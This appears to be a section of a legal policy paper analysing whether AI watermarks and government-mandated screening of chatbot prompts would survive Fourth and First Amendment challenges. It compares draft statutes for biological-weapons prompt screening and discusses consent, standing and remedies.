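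If the check is a search, the government might be able to invoke the special-needs doctrine, because tracing disinformation isn't obviously ordinary crime control. It would then have trouble showing that the programme works, since most private messages are too short to score reliably and a propagandist can reword the text first. The programme would mostly catch ordinary users who had broken no law, so a judge might well compare it to Georgia's drug test for political candidates in *Chandler*. Courts would probably strike the scanning down.

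### Marks that identify the user

A watermark can also identify the person who used the system. Many colour laser printers already print tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date. An AI company could similarly embed a serial number in each picture and keep a table linking the numbers to accounts. California's "unique identifier" could be used this way if a company kept such records. The Act defines the system data that its tools must show as data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. This limits what the public sees, but it doesn't limit what a company can look up.

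Identifying people from text is harder. Suppose a company gave each of 100 million users a separate green list and tested an anonymous essay against all of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, an unmarked essay would match about 1,000 people by chance. To keep the chance of even one false match to 1 in 1,000, the company would need a rate of 1 in 100 billion per user, which corresponds to a z-score of about 6.7. At 65% green tokens, that takes about 500 tokens rather than 200. Someone who forged a user's watermark could still make a threat appear to come from an innocent person.

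Whether the government conducts a search by reading a watermark that identifies a user is a close question, and respectable precedents support the government. In *New York v. Class* (1986), a police officer reached into a car to move papers that covered its identification number. The Supreme Court held that the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a number that the law requires cars to display. In *Raynor v. State* (2014), a suspect refused to give a DNA sample at a police station, and officers swabbed the chair he had been sitting in. Maryland's highest court held, 4 to 3, that testing the sample only to identify him was not a search. By that logic, reading the watermark in a posted picture only to identify the person who posted it would not be a search either.

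An AI user's best argument concerns what the marks reveal together. Marks on everything a person makes with AI would link their anonymous posts about an illness, a divorce and an election, which makes them closer to the location records in *Carpenter* than to a number that identifies a car. An officer who reads the mark on one public threat and then gets a warrant for the account behind it probably acts lawfully. An agency that held the key or the table, and could identify any author without asking anyone, would probably be conducting a search, at least when it identified authors systematically.

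Identity marks also raise a First Amendment problem. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down the law that required her name on them. A law requiring AI systems to put a traceable name in every political picture would face the same objection. The government could answer that a hidden number, unlike a printed name, identifies nobody until a judge allows it. That difference matters, but only if the law requires a judge's approval.

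### Can the government compel a label?

Even a mark that names no user is a kind of compelled speech, because the government requires a company to state something. A compelled-speech challenge is separate from a Fourth Amendment one and does not depend on a search. AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) found no major constitutional challenge to the Act as of May 2026, but its main duties had not yet taken effect.

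In reply, the government would rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The D.C. Circuit applied this test in 2014 to labels showing which countries meat came from, and a label saying that an AI system made a picture also states the product's origin.

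A challenger would say that a picture is not an advertisement. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which is unrelated to the phone case, the Supreme Court held that North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell donors what share of gifts had reached charity, because the facts could not be separated from protected speech. An AI picture may be satire or art, and the user may not want it to carry a message from the state. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to a law that made clinics tell patients about services, including abortion, that the state provided elsewhere.

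A rule requiring a hidden mark seems likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The mark describes the company's own product, viewers don't see it unless they look for it, and it doesn't change the picture's message. Requiring a visible label is riskier. In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parody was so large that it could fill the screen. SB 1000 reduced this risk by dropping the duty to offer users a visible label.

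Text can be watermarked only by changing which words the model picks, so a company could object that a law requiring text watermarks orders it to write differently. That objection doesn't apply to metadata. California avoids the issue by leaving text out of its law, but a state that copied Article 50 of the EU AI Act would have to answer the objection.

The platforms' duty to display marks is more open to a First Amendment challenge than the companies' duty to make them, because platforms must repeat other people's statements about other people's posts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state probably could not make platforms report how they define hate speech and extremism, since those definitions are opinions on contested subjects. Whether a file carries a signed record is a far less contestable fact. But *Zauderer* requires the disclosure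 to be true, and if somebody puts a forged mark on a genuine video of police violence, the law could make the platform tell viewers that a machine made it. The limit to standard formats reduces this risk, since signed metadata is much harder to fake than a statistical mark.

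## Design choices that help a monitoring law survive

Nine decisions about monitoring without individual warrants give lawmakers most of the guidance they have.

| Case and outcome | Who searched | Did a law compel a private party? | What they saw | Stated purpose | Who got the results | Neutral review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shultz* (1974), upheld | Banks | Yes | Records of large cash transactions | Helping criminal, tax and regulatory investigations | Treasury | None before reporting |
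| *Burger* (1987), upheld | Police | Owner had to allow entry | Junkyard, parts and records | Reducing car theft | Police | None |
| *Skinner* (1989), upheld | Railways | In part | Alcohol and drugs in blood and urine | Preventing train accidents | Railways and their federal regulator | None |
| *Sitz* (1990), upheld | Police | No | Drivers, for about 25 seconds | Getting drunk drivers off the road | Police | None |
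| *Edmond* (2000), struck down | Police | No | Drivers, and cars that a dog sniffed | Finding drugs | Police | None |
| *Ferguson* (2001), unconstitutional without consent | Public hospital | No | Cocaine in urine | Getting pregnant patients into treatment | Hospital, then police | None |
| *MacWade* (2006), upheld | Police | No | Bags big enough for a bomb | Preventing a subway bombing | Police | None |
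| *Patel* (2015), struck down | Police | Hotels had to show registers | Guest records | Deterring crime in hotels | Police | None, and arrest for refusing |
| *Hasbajrami* (2019 and 2025), collection upheld, queries needed a warrant | Companies, then agents | Yes | Content of messages | Foreign intelligence | Intelligence agencies and FBI | Yearly court approval of the rules |

Keeping results from the police, setting fixed rules and providing neutral review do not decide these cases on their own. Courts upheld three programmes in which the police received the results. The Indianapolis roadblocks were struck down even though officers followed written orders and stopped a set number of cars. Nearly all the programmes lacked review by a neutral person, and its absence mattered in *Patel* because hotel owners faced arrest for refusing a demand.

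The immediate effect of the search explains more. Stopping a drunk driver or finding a bomb removes a danger on the spot, whereas the Indianapolis and Charleston searches produced evidence. *Burger* and *Shultz* don't fit this pattern because both programmes served criminal investigations, but they concerned businesses and their records. Most of the programmes that courts upheld also left officials little choice about whom to search. The exceptions are *Burger* and Section 702, under which analysts pick the foreign targets. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and only Section 702 involved officials reading what people had written. A law on prompts would therefore go further than anything in the table that courts have approved for people inside the United States.

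### A weak draft

Suppose Congress wants large AI providers to screen prompts for help with biological weapons, and somebody in a hurry writes this:

1. Providers with over a million monthly users shall screen all conversations for content relating to biological weapons or other serious threats to public safety.
2. They shall immediately send flagged conversations to the FBI, with the user's name and chat history.
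3. They shall keep all conversations for five years and give agencies access on request.
4. Agencies may use what they receive for any lawful purpose.
5. A provider that does not comply shall pay $1 million a day.
6. Providers' terms of service shall state that users consent to screening.

The words "other serious threats" in clause 1 could cover drug dealing, which invites a comparison with *Edmond*. If Congress offered no evidence that chatbots help people make such weapons, *Chandler* would endanger the clause too. Clause 2 repeats the arrangement with the police that failed in *Ferguson*, and it exposes a named person's conversations without a judge's approval, which *Chatrie* makes very risky. Clause 3 has the same problem as New York's demand for data on every Airbnb host, but it covers far more private material. Clause 4 would permit later searches of the kind that required a warrant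 in Hasbajrami's case. Clause 5 leaves out the hearing that *Patel* requires, and clause 6 relies on a theory of consent that federal appeals courts have increasingly rejected.

Congress should also consider whether it needs to order screening at all. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and a court would probably treat that as a private company's choice. If Congress ordered the same screening, it would become a government search under *Skinner*, but the order would also reach providers that don't screen.

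### The same law, redrafted

1. Providers shall screen only for practical steps to make, strengthen or spread an agent on the published federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and shall refuse to give them.
2. A trained employee shall read each flagged exchange. If it meets the definition, the provider shall send that exchange, without the user's name, to a biosecurity office in the health department.
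3. The office may obtain the name, or any other conversation, only with a warrant. If a life is in immediate danger, it may act first and apply to a judge within 48 hours.
4. Providers shall store nothing from the screening of unflagged conversations, and they and the office shall delete dismissed flags after 30 days. Agencies may use the rest only to prevent or prosecute biological attacks, and no court may admit it for another purpose.
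5. A provider may challenge a demand before a judge, on its own behalf or its users', before it owes any penalty. It shall preserve the disputed records and keep refusing dangerous requests in the meantime.
6. An independent inspector shall test the filters every year and publish the numbers of flags, referrals and errors.
7. Providers shall tell users plainly that screening takes place.
8. This Act, and every order under it, ends after three years.

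Each change makes the law less effective. The narrow trigger protects a student writing about the Soviet weapons programme, but it misses an organism that isn't on the list and a recipe split into a dozen innocent-looking questions. Publishing the list also lets an attacker see what to avoid. Congress could keep the technical details secret and show them only to a judge, though that would make it harder for anyone else to check how narrow the trigger is.

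Sending flags to biologists first is slower and may stop agencies from combining what they know. The 9/11 Commission found that in August 2001 an FBI analyst misread the rules separating intelligence from criminal work and kept criminal investigators out of the search for a man who became one of the hijackers. A drafter can reduce this danger by stating exactly when the office may call the police. The FBI should also not help design the filters, since the Charleston programme ran into trouble partly because police and prosecutors helped plan it.

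Of these choices, the warrant rule may hinder the office the most. The office might read an alarming exchange and be unable to tell whether the user is a vaccine researcher, because it can't get the user's name without a warrant. One exchange will often fall short of probable cause, but a judge could issue a warrant when the user's intent is clear, since attempting to develop a biological agent as a weapon is already a federal crime. Letting laboratories register their accounts in advance would resolve many of the unclear cases. The rule covers other conversations as well as names because in *Chatrie* police got extra data without returning to the magistrate, and that data showed three people's trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

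Deleting dismissed flags can also lose useful information, since two flags six months apart may mean something together. The hearing has very little downside, because the provider must keep blocking dangerous requests while it argues its case.

The inspector would test the filter with invented prompts, because counting the threats it missed in real use would mean reading a sample of innocent people's chats. The test would cover only the attacks that the inspector thought of, so nobody would know how many real ones got through. Oversight would still help. The NSA's problems with "about" collection came to light because the agency had to return to a judge every year. The use of surveillance tools can also grow quickly once they exist. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

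An expiry date makes Congress look at those numbers, but the law could lapse during a real threat. The clause terminates "every order" as well as the Act because collection under Section 702 continued after the section expired in June 2026.

### Can rules replace suspicion?

Most of these clauses are meant to make up for the lack of any reason to suspect a particular user. Scholars disagree about whether rules can do that.

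Brensike Primus (2010) argues in *Disentangling Administrative Searches* that courts have confused two kinds of search. A dragnet covers everyone in an area or activity, as a roadblock does. A "special subpopulation" search covers people whom courts think have less privacy to lose, such as pupils at school. Courts gradually lost the ability to set meaningful limits on either kind by putting both in one category, so Brensike Primus wants to separate them again. If courts did, a government lawyer defending the screening of every AI prompt should have to rely on *Sitz* and *MacWade*, not on the school drug-testing cases, because that screening is a dragnet and chatbot users are not a group with reduced privacy.

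Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, would look to administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules. In *Domestic Surveillance of Public Activities and Transactions with Third Parties*, he calls programmes that reach large numbers of mostly innocent people "panvasive", a blend of pervasive and invasive. Slobogin (2023) applies the idea to programmes like Baltimore's aerial filming. A legislature would have to authorise the programme, and the police would have to put their rules out for public comment, defend them in court and apply them even-handedly. He argues that if these conditions were met, the warrant and probable cause requirements would be irrelevant. Here he directly disagrees with the appeals court that struck down the Baltimore programme.

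Richard Worf argues for even more deference from judges, saying that when a legislature has authorised a search of a whole group, courts should generally uphold it if it has a rational basis, because groups can protect themselves through politics. Screening everybody's prompts fits that theory fairly well, since legislators use chatbots too. But the classifier would flag some people more often than others, and a biology student whose English confuses it has little political power. *Chandler* is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because the Court struck down drug tests that Georgia's legislature had authorised and that applied to candidates for its own seats.

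Slobogin's conditions seem a good minimum, and the redraft would meet most of them. They are less convincing as a complete substitute for warrants, because a majority can vote for monitoring that mostly burdens other people, and the public can't usefully comment on filters whose details are secret.

The deletion and use clause belongs to a separate dispute, over whether the Fourth Amendment limits what officers do with material after they collect it. Lipman (2018), in *Protecting Privacy with Fourth Amendment Use Restrictions*, points out that such use has not traditionally counted as a search, and argues that the amendment should limit it. Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* describes a hypothetical 2030 in which a terrorist leader announces that a dozen hidden cells will attack. Few voters would then resist sensors in every subway station, and a rule on how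 police may use the recordings might be the only limit left.

Ric Simmons opposes most such rules in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions*, arguing that they discourage tighter limits on collection, leave the government holding huge amounts of private data, and sometimes hinder legitimate police work. Census records show the danger of the government holding so much data. Congress lifted their confidentiality in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans living around Washington. A later Congress could also lift the confidentiality of prompts. Simmons's objection is very strong against a law that keeps everyone's chats for five years and relies on a promise not to misuse them, but weaker against the redraft, which lets the government see an unflagged conversation only with a warrant or in an emergency.

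### Does clicking "I agree" count as consent?

Clause 6 of the weak draft would make the other clauses unnecessary if it worked, because a person who consents to a search can't complain about it. Kerr (2024) found in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* that most courts to face the question had treated terms of service as giving up Fourth Amendment rights. In a Pennsylvania case, campus police at a private college investigated a dormitory robbery by asking which accounts had been logged in to the building's wifi. Only one belonged to a man who didn't live there. The state's supreme court held in 2021 that he had abandoned any privacy claim by accepting a computer policy stating that students should expect no privacy.

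The wording of a service's terms can decide whether its users have consented to a search. A federal judge in New York held that a defendant had consented to police searches by using AOL, whose terms described actively helping the police, but not by using the chat service Omegle, whose terms mentioned the police only in passing.

Federal appeals courts have since moved the other way. Anello and Albert (2026), in *Can an ISP's Terms of Service Defeat Fourth Amendment Protections?*, count the Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits against the government. The Eleventh Circuit is on the government's side because of a 2003 case about customers who sent cash by FedEx although the packaging warned that the company might open it. The Second and Sixth Circuits compared an internet company to a hotel, where guests know that a maid may come in but don't expect the police. The Fourth Circuit compared it to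 the telephone company in *Katz*, whose ability to monitor calls didn't lead callers to expect the government to listen too.

In those cases, Google had told users that it "may" review their files, and the courts suggested that the result might differ if Google had firmly stated that it would monitor everything. The Second Circuit also stressed that federal law did not require Google to scan. Users could make neither argument under a law that ordered screening.

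The government should not be able to weaken people's rights by ordering a company to announce that they have none. The Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Smith*, where it imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter all homes without warrants. The Court suggested that people might then stop expecting privacy but would still have the Fourth Amendment's protection.

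Kerr also rejects consent of this kind because the terms are an agreement between a customer and a company, while consent to a search depends on what passes between a person and an officer. He adds that hardly anyone reads the terms. When researchers invented a social media site whose terms obliged users to hand over their first-born child, 74% of participants never opened the terms, and only about 7% objected.

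Kerr has the better argument, so the redraft asks providers to give notice and does not claim that users have consented. Notice still helps the government a little, because a search that people expect is less intrusive. A different rule applies when the government is the provider. In 2000 the Fourth Circuit held that a CIA employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his internet use at work after the agency warned that it would monitor that use.

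### Who can sue, and what they win

Secrecy makes surveillance hard to challenge. On the day Section 702 became law, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued because they often talked to people abroad whom the government might target. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the case by 5 votes to 4 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue over an injury. They couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their own messages. Some had paid to travel and meet contacts in person, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

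A public law that screens every conversation removes one obstacle to suing, since every user can show that it applies to them. The Second Circuit let the ACLU sue over the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015 because the group's own phone company had been ordered to supply them. The government would probably reply with *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit agency had wrongly labelled thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files were never sent to anyone had no injury to sue over. By that reasoning, a user whose chat was filtered but that no person saw might have no injury either. The user could answer that an unconstitutional search is itself an injury, which seems likely to succeed if the court accepts that filtering is a search.

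Providers can sue more easily than users because they face the orders and the fines. Hans (2018) argued that, under the third-party doctrine, only businesses could assert rights over data the government collected, even when the data described individuals. *Chatrie* has improved the users' position, but a user who never learns of a demand still can't object to it. The redraft therefore lets a provider assert its users' rights, as Yahoo did in *In re Directives*.

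Differences between companies also make it harder to challenge the law as written. In 2008 the full Sixth Circuit refused to strike down a statute on access to email, partly because providers' terms varied and some might weaken their users' privacy. Steven Warshak, who had brought the challenge, won his Fourth Amendment argument two years later on the facts of his own case. If a court strikes down one clause, it usually leaves the rest in force, so Congress should say which clauses depend on each other. Otherwise providers might have to keep screening everyone after a court had struck down the safeguards.

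Someone who wins such a lawsuit gets a court order to stop the monitoring. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges generally can't apply that order to everyone in the country if a narrower one would protect the plaintiffs, so a user who wanted to stop the whole programme would probably have to bring a class action.

A criminal defendant may show that a search law is unconstitutional and still go to prison. In *Krull*, a Chicago detective relying on an inspection law found stolen cars in a wrecker's yard the day before a federal court struck the law down. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence, reasoning that excluding it would not deter an officer who had simply followed a statute. It left exceptions for cases where the legislature wholly abandoned its duty to pass constitutional laws, or where the statute was so plainly invalid that a reasonable officer would have known. Justice O'Connor,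 dissenting, warned that the rule gives legislatures a grace period during which officers can collect evidence under unconstitutional laws.

Chatrie may gain little from his victory. His trial judge ruled that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left the good-faith question to the Fourth Circuit. The evidence he wanted to exclude may also include a gun, nearly $100,000 in banded notes and his confession.

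Congress can provide stronger remedies than the Constitution does. The Stored Communications Act already lets people sue the United States for wilful violations and recover at least $10,000. The redraft's ban on using flagged chats for other purposes would bind judges directly, so prosecutors couldn't avoid it by pleading good faith, and some people guilty of serious crimes would go free as a result.
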